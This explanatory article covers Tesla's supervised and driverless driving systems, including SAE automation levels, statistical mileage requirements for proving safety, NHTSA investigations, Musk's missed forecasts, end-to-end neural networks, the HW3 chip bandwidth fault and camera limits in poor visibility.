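# Tesla's self-driving: the gap between supervised driver assistance and driverless operation

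## What separates driver assistance from self-driving

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised). It uses cameras and a computer in the car to steer, brake, change lanes and follow a route, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Since June 2025 Tesla has also run a ride service, Robotaxi, in which some of the cars carry passengers with nobody on board to supervise. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a larger driverless service, which operates commercially in eight states according to Ehsan (2026), *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*.

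A customer's Tesla on FSD (Supervised) differs from a Robotaxi in the jobs that Tesla leaves to a human, and in how much evidence it would take to show that the car can do those jobs too. A passenger might notice little difference, because both cars may be a Model Y, Tesla's compact SUV, and both may complete a trip without anyone touching the wheel.

### Who watches the road and who acts when something fails

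Engineers and regulators mostly use the terms in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), a standard from a professional association of vehicle engineers. *J3016* sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The classification starts with the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the surroundings and responding to them, but not choosing the destination. A separate job, called fallback, begins when the system breaks down or meets conditions outside its design. It ends either with a person driving on or with the car in a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

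| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | System | Human driver | Human driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Human, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The standard illustrates the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 with a faulty brake that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver must notice the drift and then correct it or switch the system off. At Level 4, the system detects the drift, corrects the car's position and drives slowly to a safe stop. Anyone inside is a passenger and may be asleep. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may look away from the road but must take over within seconds when the system prompts them.

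Manufacturers assign these levels, and no test measures them. SAE International defines a level by the roles the designer intends for the human and the system. FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system because Tesla makes the driver responsible for watching, and it would remain one even if the driver had to step in only once a year. Similarly, a prototype designed for Level 4 keeps that level while a test driver sits behind the wheel, so having a safety monitor, an employee who can stop or take over the car, does not by itself make a Robotaxi Level 2. A higher level does not mean a safer car, because a company can give its system the Level 4 role before the system is safe enough for it.

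### Limits of place, and help from a distance

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, areas, speeds, weather and hours its maker designed it for. A Level 4 system has to recognise the edge of that domain and bring the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over. A narrow domain makes this much easier. SAE International points out that airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because nothing unexpected can get onto the track. Driverless taxi companies usually define part of their domain with a boundary on a map, called a geofence.

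Level and domain are separate measurements, and Tesla's products differ widely on both. FSD (Supervised) works on most kinds of road in the countries that allow it because a human driver handles its failures. A Robotaxi with no supervisor has to handle its own failures, and Tesla keeps it inside mapped zones. The wide range of roads where FSD (Supervised) works is therefore weak evidence of how soon it could operate without a driver.

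Engineers call it an intervention or a disengagement when a human takes over from the system. Many are trivial, such as when the driver wants a different lane or loses patience at a junction. An intervention is critical if a crash or a serious traffic violation was likely without it. Someone has to judge afterwards what would probably have happened, which is one reason counts from different sources are hard to compare.

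Cars without a driver also get human help. AVSC (2023), a best-practice guide from an industry body called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, describes remote assistance as guidance from afar without direct control of the vehicle. For example, if a car stops for a large object in its lane, a remote employee can look through its cameras, see that the object is an empty bag and tell the car that it may proceed. The car still does the driving. If the employee steers or brakes, that is remote driving, and it changes the classification. SAE International (2021) gives the example of a driverless car that needs help with a passing manoeuvre. The car is Level 3 if its design relies on a remote person to drive it past, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions that the car carries out itself. An empty driver's seat is therefore weak evidence of Level 4 until one knows what the remote staff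 do.

### Tesla's products in December 2026

Autopilot, Tesla's oldest system, is a Level 2 aid meant mainly for highways. Tesla dropped it from new cars in the United States and Canada in January 2026, though many older cars still have it. FSD (Supervised), also Level 2, has 1.7 million paying users worldwide, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). Its version 15 began to reach North American cars on 21 November, according to *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Ehsan reports that FSD (Supervised) had approval in nine EU countries and more than 100,000 customers there as of Tesla's third-quarter filing. Tesla's Chinese arm has renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving (刘, 2026), but China has yet to approve it fully. Robotaxi operates in eight cities in Texas and Florida, partly without a supervisor in the car, and Tesla plans to admit owners' cars to the service in 2027. The Cybercab, a two-seater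 without a steering wheel or pedals, carries Robotaxi passengers in the Austin and Dallas areas, with Miami to follow this month. Tesla also intends to sell "a few" to private buyers in December for $29,990 plus $299 a month, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. These will run only in geofenced zones, and Musk admits that the software for private owners is unfinished. Tesla has not released Unsupervised, its term for driving with no human responsible for watching the road, to customers' ordinary cars.

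### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe alone

Trusting a system without its driver requires evidence that it rarely causes deaths, and a short calculation shows how many miles of driving that evidence takes. Suppose a system causes deaths at a constant true rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). If that chance is below 5%, a clean record over *n* miles is enough to reject the rate *r* with 95% confidence. The borderline is e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *rn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

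*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to the death rate of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show that a driverless system does no worse, a company's cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

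The figure is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the system's death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, would require a company to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They conclude that test driving alone cannot prove a car safe before its release.

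The human benchmark can also be disputed. Driverless Future, a website on the subject, argues that RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. That would lower the human rate and raise the required distance to roughly 300 million miles. Using the 2024 American death rate, which had risen to 1.20 per 100 million miles, would instead lower the requirement to 250 million miles. Neither change affects the order of magnitude. The choice of which human miles to compare against matters more, because the national average includes motorcycles, old cars, rural roads at night and drunk drivers, while a driverless taxi keeps to streets that its operator has chosen.

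Tesla's supervised miles can't show how safe its cars are without a driver. Customers have driven billions of these miles, far more than the formula requires, but a human was always there to prevent a crash, so the record reflects the driver and the software together. According to *特斯拉股东大会* (2026), an account by the Chinese financial outlet 财闻 that draws on Tesla's own safety report, Robotaxi had reached 10 million driverless miles by December 2026. Even if nobody has died in those miles, the formula rules out only death rates above 30 per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

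Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so comparing a system with human drivers on these measures takes fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the RAND study, so a system could match them with about 4 million miles without an injury or about 1.6 million without a crash. A company can therefore learn within months whether its cars crash too often. Applying that result to deaths requires assuming that a system that avoids small crashes also avoids fatal ones, which may not be true if the system fails in unusual ways.

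### Why a car can feel finished and be far from it

A hypothetical owner who drives 12,000 miles a year with FSD (Supervised) always engaged, in a car that needs critical help once every 5,000 miles, would have to step in a little over twice a year. In more than four months out of five, the owner would see no dangerous mistakes. Judging by their own experience, most people would reasonably call such a car finished.

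Without a driver to intervene, some of those critical moments would still end safely because other road users swerved or the car recovered. Even on the generous assumption that only one in ten ended in a crash, the car would crash once every 50,000 miles. By RAND's figures, human drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles, so the unsupervised car would crash about ten times as often. Many minor human crashes go unreported, and RAND's estimate that includes them, 382 per 100 million miles, lowers the ratio to about five.

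An individual owner could hardly discover that such a car crashes more often than a human driver. Someone who never intervened would still go about four years between crashes, while a typical human driver goes about 44 years between reported ones, and few people keep a car long enough to tell the two rates apart. The difference would be clear across a whole fleet. If all 1.7 million paying users drove 12,000 miles a year in such cars without supervision, they would have about 400,000 crashes a year, compared with about 39,000 for average human drivers. Under these assumptions, critical mistakes would have to become ten times rarer, or one in about 50,000 miles, just to match average drivers on crashes.

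### How the American regulator finds out and what it can do

In the United States, no authority tests a driver-assistance system before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates afterwards, in stages, if it suspects a defect. In Europe, an authority must approve a vehicle or function first, through a process called type approval.

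NHTSA starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which investigators collect complaints and crash reports, question the manufacturer, and decide whether there is enough evidence to continue. If there is, they open an engineering analysis, in which they run tests, study the crashes more closely, and better estimate how many cars the problem affects. NHTSA can then close the case or request a recall. It can also order a recall and defend the order in court, but most manufacturers recall voluntarily before that. A software recall is often an over-the-air update, so the owner doesn't have to visit a workshop.

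NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into emergency vehicles stopped on the road, and moved to an engineering analysis in June 2022. In December 2023, two years and four months after the evaluation began, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more warnings to inattentive drivers. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query to check whether the update had worked, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

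Two other procedures appear often in Tesla's record. An audit query examines whether a company is meeting its legal duties, such as reporting crashes on time. NHTSA opened one in August 2025 over Tesla's late crash reports. A defect petition lets any member of the public ask for an investigation. The law gives the agency 120 days to grant or deny a petition, but NHTSA received one about sudden acceleration in Teslas in late 2019 and did not deny it until January 2021. Granting a petition opens an investigation but is not a finding of a defect.

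NHTSA learns of many of the crashes through its Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, which requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if the automation was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The order covers those 30 seconds because a driver who sees a collision coming will usually brake or grab the wheel, which switches the system off, and some systems hand back control when they can no longer handle the situation. If only crashes with the system engaged at impact counted, many of its worst failures would be recorded as human driving. The 30-second rule also includes some crashes that the system did not cause, so a report under the order is not a finding of fault.

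Crash-reporting rules are stricter for driverless cars. Since a June 2025 amendment, companies must report a Level 2 crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, if a car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag opens. For automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), they must also report minor crashes with about $1,000 or more of property damage. The two sets of reports are therefore not directly comparable, and neither includes the miles driven, which are needed to calculate a crash rate. Only some cars transmit crash data automatically, so some manufacturers learn of more of their crashes and report more of them.

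### The dates Musk has promised

Musk has forecast driverless Teslas for a decade, nearly always for the current year or the next. In January 2025 he said of the people who call him the boy who cried wolf, "there's a damn wolf this time and you can drive it" (Fortune, 2025). His forecasts range from a single demonstration drive to a worldwide service. Some of what he promised has arrived, late and on a small scale.

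- **October 2016:** a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Tesla made no such drive by then.
- **February 2019:** the cars would be "feature complete" that year, able to collect their owner in a car park and finish the trip without an intervention. "That is not a question mark," he added, according to *List of predictions for autonomous Tesla vehicles by Elon Musk*. They were not.
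- **April 2019:** over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, "for sure". Tesla carried its first Robotaxi passengers in 2025.
- **2020:** the basic functions of Level 5 by the end of the year, as Electrek (2026) recounts. FSD is still Level 2.
- **October 2024:** a whole year without touching the steering wheel, "soon", in the report of Hetzner (2024).
- **January 2025:** unsupervised driving by June 2025. The Austin service did open that month, with safety monitors in the cars, as Electrek notes.
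- **May 2025:** hundreds of thousands of Teslas needing no human intervention on American roads by the end of 2026, according to Gambrell and Condon, in *Musk vows to put hundreds of thousands of self-driving Teslas*, an Associated Press story. With weeks to go, Tesla runs its driverless cars in eight cities.
- **November 2025:** permission for drivers to text at the wheel within "the next month or two", in remarks that Sherwood News collected from that year's shareholder meeting.
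- **January 2026:** approval of FSD in Europe and China in February. 刘 reports that in December he was still hoping for China and for approval across the EU.
- **April 2026:** unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the last quarter of 2026 "at the earliest", according to Electrek.
- **3 December 2026:** at the shareholder meeting near Austin, Musk said he was 99% confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", as Ehsan reports. Taken literally, that is Level 5, with no limits of place. At the same meeting he urged care about how fast the company expands.

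## Tesla's driving software and the computers it runs on

Musk's forecasts up to 2020 were about a different kind of software from the one Tesla sells now. At that time, Tesla's engineers wrote rules in ordinary code for most of the car's driving decisions. Since 2024, those decisions have been made by a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour in training, where a very large set of numbers, called weights, is adjusted until the program's output matches examples. Tesla's examples are mostly videos of people driving. The network can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but its mistakes are harder to trace, and each larger version needs a more powerful computer in the car. About 4 million Teslas have a computer that is not powerful enough for the larger versions.

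### The older design: a map, then rules

Tesla's engineers described the older design at AI Day 2021 and AI Day 2022. Eight cameras around the car each took 36 pictures a second, and after Tesla began dropping radar in 2021, they supplied nearly all of the car's information about its surroundings. One network turned each picture into a compact description of its edges, textures and shapes. The next stage merged the eight descriptions into a single map seen from above, which Tesla called the vector space. For each spot on the map, the network had learned which parts of which pictures to use. Merging the pictures before looking for objects helps when, for example, a long lorry beside the car fills parts of three pictures. Software that looks for objects in each picture separately finds three pieces of lorry and then has to work out how they join.

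The network also stored descriptions from the last few moments and the last stretch of road, so the car could keep track of a cyclist hidden behind a van or a turn arrow it had already driven over. In 2022 Tesla added an occupancy network, which marked small blocks of space around the car as full or empty. It could detect an overturned trailer as an obstacle without recognising it as a trailer.

The planner then used the map to generate many possible manoeuvres. It scored each for collision risk, comfort and travel time, chose the best and smoothed it into a path. Tesla said in 2021 that the planner could compare 2,500 options for a lane change in 1.5 milliseconds. Engineers chose the scoring criteria and wrote separate rules for situations such as stop signs.

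In this arrangement, the planner receives only the information the map can represent. For a pedestrian on the kerb, that might be a position, a speed and a likely direction. A human driver would also notice if the pedestrian was looking at a phone. Engineers could add a field for that to the map and a rule for using it, but they would need more fields and rules for other cases, such as a child chasing a ball.

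### One network from the cameras to the steering

Version 12 reached customers in early 2024. Tesla wrote in its release notes that a single end-to-end network, trained on millions of video clips, replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city streets. Highway driving stayed on the older software until late that year.

"End-to-end" describes how Tesla trains the system. In the older design, engineers trained the vision networks to draw an accurate map and tuned the planner separately. An end-to-end network learns from clips of human driving. Whenever its proposed steering differs from the human's, training adjusts all the weights, including the ones that interpret the images. If a pedestrian's posture helps predict when a good driver slows down, the network can learn to use posture without being programmed to.

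Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, defended the approach in a talk at the computer-vision conference ICCV in October 2025. He showed one flock of birds that meant to cross the road and another that meant to stay where it was. A driver can tell the two apart at a glance, but it is hard to define what a vision module should pass to a planner to convey the difference. He also said that half a minute of camera video, together with the route, sound and the car's own motion, comes to around two billion pieces of input, from which the network has to produce two numbers, for steering and acceleration.

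Each later version has been larger or has taken in more detail. Version 13, in late 2024, used the full resolution of the newer cameras at 36 pictures a second. For version 14, in 2025, Musk promised a network with about ten times as many weights. Version 15 can draw the car's surroundings and intended path on the screen as it drives, which Tesla calls Reality View. According to 凤凰网科技, Tesla says that version 15 handles critical safety scenarios 25 times as well as the previous version. That figure is hard to interpret without a list of the scenarios and the older version's failure rate. A system that used to fail half of its staged tests and now fails 2% has improved 25-fold, but it could still be far from safe without a driver supervising.

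On Tesla's October earnings call, a shareholder asked when unsupervised driving would come to customers' cars. Elluswamy answered that the software in the company's driverless Robotaxis would reach customers with version 15, "somewhere around Q2 next year" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Version 15 began to reach customers a month later, but they still have to supervise it.

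### Why copying good drivers isn't enough

Imitation learning, which trains a network on recordings of an expert, has a well-known weakness. Good drivers rarely get into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. If the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, the network has had little training on how to steer back, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was.

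Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Take a task of *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε per step as long as it stays in situations its teacher has shown it. In the worst case it never recovers from a mistake. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding this up over the whole task gives

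ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

or about ε*T*²/2. Ross and Bagnell state the limit as ε*T*². A learner that could recover at once from each mistake would have a cost of only about ε*T*.

A car that makes 36 decisions a second makes 2,160 in a minute of driving. If it errs once in a million decisions and always recovers immediately, the expected number of bad decisions in that minute is about 0.002. If it never recovers, so that every decision after the first error is also bad, the expected number is about 2.3, more than a thousand times as high. Doubling the drive to two minutes doubles the expected number for the car that recovers and quadruples it for the car that doesn't.

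Real driving falls somewhere between these cases. Lane markings and kerbs give a drifting car plenty of cues for getting back, and other drivers make room. But the calculation explains why a low error rate on recorded clips is a poor predictor of how well a network will drive once it controls the car, and why long trips without anyone to correct the system are much harder than short ones.

Networks trained on recorded driving can also learn the wrong lesson. Codevilla, Santana, López and colleagues trained networks on simulated driving in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) and found that some cars stopped and never set off again. In the recordings, a stopped car nearly always stays still for the next instant, so the network had learned to associate zero speed with staying still.

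### Rare clips, human labellers and simulated driving

One remedy is to collect the missing examples. In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed letting the learner drive while the expert marks what they would have done at each point. Those corrections are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats. The data then include the awkward positions that the learner's mistakes lead to and that the expert alone would never reach. Under suitable conditions, the total error grows roughly in proportion to *T*.

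Tesla's customers do something similar when they take over from FSD (Supervised) after it has driven into difficulty, and the cameras record how they get the car out. The fleet's size also helps Tesla collect rare events, since an event that happens once in 10 million miles will happen about a hundred times in a billion miles. Elluswamy said in his talk that the fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Most of it is ordinary and adds nothing new to the network's training, so Tesla has to pick out the unusual moments.

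People still do much of that work. In May 2026 Reuters published interviews with a former Tesla self-driving engineer and nine former data labellers, who had marked up clips from customers' cars. The labellers noted good and bad driving and passed problems on to engineers. Specific teams worked on the system's trouble with school buses, and a group nicknamed the "trauma team" reviewed near-misses with pedestrians. The Utah office doubled its number of labellers to about 300 in the six months before the Austin Robotaxi service opened in June 2025. Much of their work went into the launch, including mapping the service's streets in advance.

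Four of the former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects because a mistake had appeared in the news or on social media. Work on railway crossings, for example, followed news reports of Teslas failing to stop at them. This approach is reasonable for failures people have seen, but it is much less likely to find those nobody has filmed, which a driverless car will also encounter. The workers described a disorganised office with high turnover and mainly saw the clips managers assigned to them, so their accounts can't establish how often the system fails.

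Tesla also tests and trains its software in simulation. Elluswamy described a network that generates video for all the cameras and changes it in response to the car's actions. Engineers can take a real clip, let a new version of the software drive from the same starting point, and see what would have happened. They can also add a hazard, such as a car that cuts in. Simulation also allows reinforcement learning, in which the network tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to good outcomes. The network can then practise recovering from its own mistakes without the risk of a real crash.

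Other groups have found large gains from reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu, Tucker and colleagues (2022), mostly researchers at Waymo, trained a planner on more than 100,000 miles of human driving. Adding reinforcement learning cut safety failures in the hardest test scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. The planner in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2025) used no human driving data. It learned by driving 1.6 billion kilometres in simulation among copies of itself, then averaged 17.5 simulated years of continuous driving between incidents.

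That planner received the exact position of every simulated road user, but a Tesla has to work out those positions from camera images. A simulator that generates images can get them wrong, and a network trained in it may learn to exploit the errors. Progress in simulation is therefore stronger evidence that planning can be learned than that a car that relies on cameras is safe.

### Why mistakes are hard to trace and fixes can backfire

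If a car with the older design drove through a red light, an engineer could check whether the recorded map showed the light as red. If it did, the fault lay with the planner, and the engineer could find the rule, correct it and test the planner alone. In an end-to-end network, the same weights affect how the car responds to red lights, cyclists and parked vans, and no single weight represents a rule.

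Elluswamy disputes that such a network is a black box. He said that Tesla's can also produce a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, lists of objects and signs, and explanations in words that engineers can inspect. These outputs can help narrow down a fault. However, nothing forces the steering to match them, so a network could correctly identify a red light in its outputs and still drive the car through it.

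Fixing one behaviour can change others. If engineers want better behaviour at railway crossings, they add clips of railway crossings and train again. Training moves the weights towards whatever lowers the average error over the entire collection, which can change how the car behaves at tram tracks or ordinary junctions. The added clips also leave every other kind of clip with a smaller share of the training. The labellers who spoke to Reuters said each update improved some behaviours and made others worse. Two large screens in the Utah office showed the miles between driver interventions, and a former employee said the figure "would go up and down like the stock market". Hand-written rules can conflict too, but an engineer can usually see which situations a rule covers.

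Kalra and Paddock's formula, which requires 275 million miles without a death, assumes that the system has a constant death rate. Each new version of Tesla's software drives somewhat differently, so the company can't simply add up the miles driven by versions 13, 14 and 15. Someone has to judge how many of the earlier versions' miles should count, and the case for counting them is weaker when the network has changed more.

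Researchers still disagree about how well end-to-end driving works, partly because of how they test it. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with distinct stages for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, all trained together to improve the final plan. The system more than halved the collision rate of an earlier camera-based method in a test where the network proposes a path for a recorded drive and a program checks whether that path would have hit anything. The car never follows the proposed path, so errors can't compound. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2024) found that a simple network with no camera images, and little information beyond the car's own motion, scored about as well on this kind of test, largely because most of the recorded cars were going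 straight ahead.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) compared learned planners with a basic one that used hand-written rules to follow the centre of the lane and keep its distance. The learned planners were better at predicting what the human driver had done, but the basic planner drove better when the simulated car had to follow its own plan.

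These experiments used far less data than Tesla has, and newer work on reinforcement learning has weakened the case for rules. With millions of cars, Tesla may well get past limits that stopped a university team. But the academic results are a reason to give less weight to one common kind of evidence, how closely a network's plan matches a human's. Miles driven with the network in control are more informative, provided that someone counts the failures.

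### How memory speed limits the network

Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel, Ettinger and colleagues (2025) reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* that larger networks with more training perform better, though with diminishing returns, including in simulations where the network controls the car. But a car can use a larger network only if its computer can run it dozens of times a second. Tesla fitted a computer called Hardware 3 (HW3) from 2019 and began to replace it with AI4 in 2023.

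Either computer can multiply numbers much faster than it can fetch them from its main memory. Each chip has a small, very fast store beside its calculating units. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, an AI4 chip has three such stores of 32 mebibytes each, about 100 million bytes in all. A network with a billion weights, at one byte per weight, takes up ten times that space. The chip therefore has to read most of the weights from main memory again for every new set of pictures. The speed of that memory, its bandwidth, sets a limit:

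bytes of weights per frame × frames per second ≤ memory bandwidth.

A network with one gigabyte of weights, run at 36 frames a second, needs to read 36 gigabytes per second (GB/s) from memory. Tesla published memory bandwidths of 68 GB/s for each HW3 chip and 224 GB/s for each AI4 chip, so the network would use about half of an HW3 chip's bandwidth and a sixth of an AI4 chip's. For AI5, the chip after AI4, Tom's Hardware estimated 768 to 1,536 GB/s from the memory packages on a sample that Musk showed. The table divides each bandwidth by 36 to give the largest set of weights that one chip could read per frame.

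| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Weights per frame, at most |
|---|---|---|
| HW3, as advertised | 68 GB/s | 1.9 GB |
| HW3, at one eighth of AI4 | 28 GB/s | 0.8 GB |
| AI4 | 224 GB/s | 6.2 GB |
| AI5, estimate by Tom's Hardware | 768–1,536 GB/s | 21–43 GB |

The real limits are lower, because camera images and intermediate results also pass through the same memory. Engineers can partly get around these limits by storing each weight in fewer bits, removing weights that matter little, or running the network less often. Running it at 18 frames a second instead of 36 would let the chip read twice as many weights per frame, but a car at motorway speed (30 metres per second) would travel 1.7 metres between frames instead of 0.8.

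Each computer has two chips, and splitting a network between them would also raise the limit. But in 2019 Tesla presented the second chip as a backup in case one failed, and a driverless car needs a backup more than a supervised one does.

AI4 improved on HW3 much more in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic speed. SemiAnalysis calculates that an AI4 chip performs about 122 trillion operations a second, roughly 1.7 times as many as an HW3 chip, while its advertised memory bandwidth is about 3.3 times as high. The firm took this as a sign that HW3's limited bandwidth had made it hard to keep the chip's calculating units busy.

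### The fault in HW3

On 3 December 2026, at the shareholder meeting near Austin, an owner asked Musk about the low memory bandwidth of HW3, the chip in about 4 million cars. He answered that its effective bandwidth was about an eighth of AI4's, though Tesla had designed it to be about a third. He blamed the network controller, which moves data between parts of the chip, and said the fault came from a design Tesla had licensed from another company. He compared it to a hardware defect, according to IT之家's *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), but did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the problem.

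An eighth of 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, or about 40% of the figure that Tesla advertised in 2019. Electrek made this calculation in its report on the meeting, which WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) cites. The result is inferred from Musk's ratio, and nobody has published a measurement. It also assumes that AI4 reaches its full rated speed. That rating is uncertain, since Electrek (2026) gave about 384 GB/s for AI4 in April, an eighth of which would be 48 GB/s.

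Musk had already said in April that HW3 had an eighth of AI4's bandwidth. Until then, Tesla had explained HW3's shortcomings by saying that self-driving needed more computing power than it had expected. Tesla's published figures gave a ratio of about a third, and the discrepancy was unexplained until Musk mentioned the fault.

At its advertised bandwidth, HW3 could comfortably run the one-gigabyte network above at 36 frames a second. With the fault, at 28 GB/s, it could manage 28 frames a second at most. But the fault alone probably didn't keep these cars from driving unsupervised. Without it, HW3 would still have had less than a third of AI4's bandwidth, and Tesla has not yet released unsupervised driving to customers with AI4 either. Owners of HW3 cars now get a cut-down version 14, called v14 Lite. According to WinFuture, Musk neither promised them version 15 nor ruled it out.

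### What Tesla promised owners

In 2016 Tesla told buyers that "all Tesla cars being produced now have full self-driving hardware". Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026) recounts that Tesla sold the software on that basis for years, at up to $15,000. The 2016 cars had a computer older than HW3, and it proved too weak. In March 2019 Musk wrote, in a post that Teslarati reproduces, that everyone who had bought Full Self-Driving would get HW3 free, with no change to the sensors or wiring. Tesla did upgrade earlier cars this way.

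One customer who had not bought Full Self-Driving wanted to subscribe to it by the month, and Tesla asked for $1,000 to upgrade the car's computer first. According to Electrek (2025), a judge ordered Tesla in 2022 to do the upgrade for free because the company had said the car already had the necessary hardware.

Replacing HW3 is harder. Electrek pointed out that AI4 has a different shape and uses different power and camera cables, so Tesla would have to design a new version for older cars. The newer cameras also have about five times as many pixels. Musk at first insisted that the HW3 cameras were good enough, but when asked whether the computer was, he replied, "We don't actually know the answer to that."

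On the earnings call of 22 April 2026, Musk said HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk just made an admission about Tesla*. He proposed building "microfactories" in major cities to fit older cars with new computers and cameras. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) described the remedies as likely to be costly for Tesla.

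By July the plan had become vaguer. Musk said that an upgrade would make financial sense "at some point" and that Tesla would want to use either an improved AI4 chip or AI5. In October, shareholders voted a question about free HW3 upgrades into fifth place on the list for the earnings call. Lambert reported that Tesla skipped it and answered lower-ranked questions.

The December offer was smaller. Owners who bought Full Self-Driving can move it to a new Tesla with AI4 at no charge and will get a discount on the car, though Musk gave no amount or starting date. He announced no replacement computers, so owners have to buy another Tesla to benefit. WinFuture cites an estimate that about 300,000 of the 4 million HW3 owners bought the software, so the offer leaves out the great majority.

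Tesla owners have brought class actions in the United States, China and Australia over the company's claims about self-driving hardware. An initiative organised in the Netherlands has about 9,500 verified participants from 42 countries, who are preparing legal action to recover the price of the software and the lost value of their cars. Musk's statement about the chip may help owners, because a court may treat a defective part differently from an honest underestimate of how much computing power self-driving would need. The outcome could depend largely on when Tesla learned of the fault, which Musk did not say.

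Tesla now says AI4 is enough for unsupervised driving, as it once said of HW3. Electrek (2025) expects AI4 to fall short as HW3 did, because Tesla tends to build larger networks for each new computer and then leave the old one behind. The evidence for AI4 is already better than it ever was for HW3, since Model Y Robotaxis with AI4 carry passengers without a supervisor, though only inside mapped zones. It is still unknown whether AI4 is enough for the range of roads that customers use.

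Tesla has been looking for more memory bandwidth. In April it was planning an improved AI4 with twice the memory, and WinFuture reports that Tesla has cancelled an interim chip, AI4.5, because of bandwidth problems. Musk has said that AI5 will be 40 times better than AI4 "by some metrics", and 凤凰网科技 reports that Tesla expects volume production in the second quarter of 2027. The first AI5 chips will go into Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

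## Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Regardless of its network size or chip speed, a Tesla relies on its cameras to drive, and low sun or fog can obscure much of their view. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation (PE24031) after companies' crash reports described four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a CarComplaints.com report. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which covers about 3.2 million cars.

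NHTSA's case is mainly about cars failing to detect when visibility gets worse, rather than whether cameras give them enough information on a clear day. A car that detects the change can alert its driver or, if it is driverless, slow down or stop. Otherwise it may carry on as if the road ahead were empty.

### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction, and in what colour. It can therefore tell a red traffic light from a green one, which radar and lidar cannot do. But it does not measure distance or speed, so the software has to work them out.

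Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes to measure the distance to an object. It also measures relative speed directly, because the echo's frequency shifts slightly when the gap to the object is opening or closing. Its picture is blurry because the beam spreads out, by an angle that depends on the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Car radars use a wavelength of about 3.9 millimetres, so an antenna 10 centimetres wide has a beam of about 2.2 degrees. At a distance of 100 metres, that beam is 3.9 metres wide, slightly wider than an American highway lane. The echo of a car stopped in the lane can merge with the echo of a sign beside it, and a radar that measures height poorly can mistake a bridge for an obstacle. Carmakers commonly had their software ignore many stationary echoes, at the risk of ignoring a stopped lorry as well. Newer "imaging" radars use many more antenna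 elements and give a much sharper picture.

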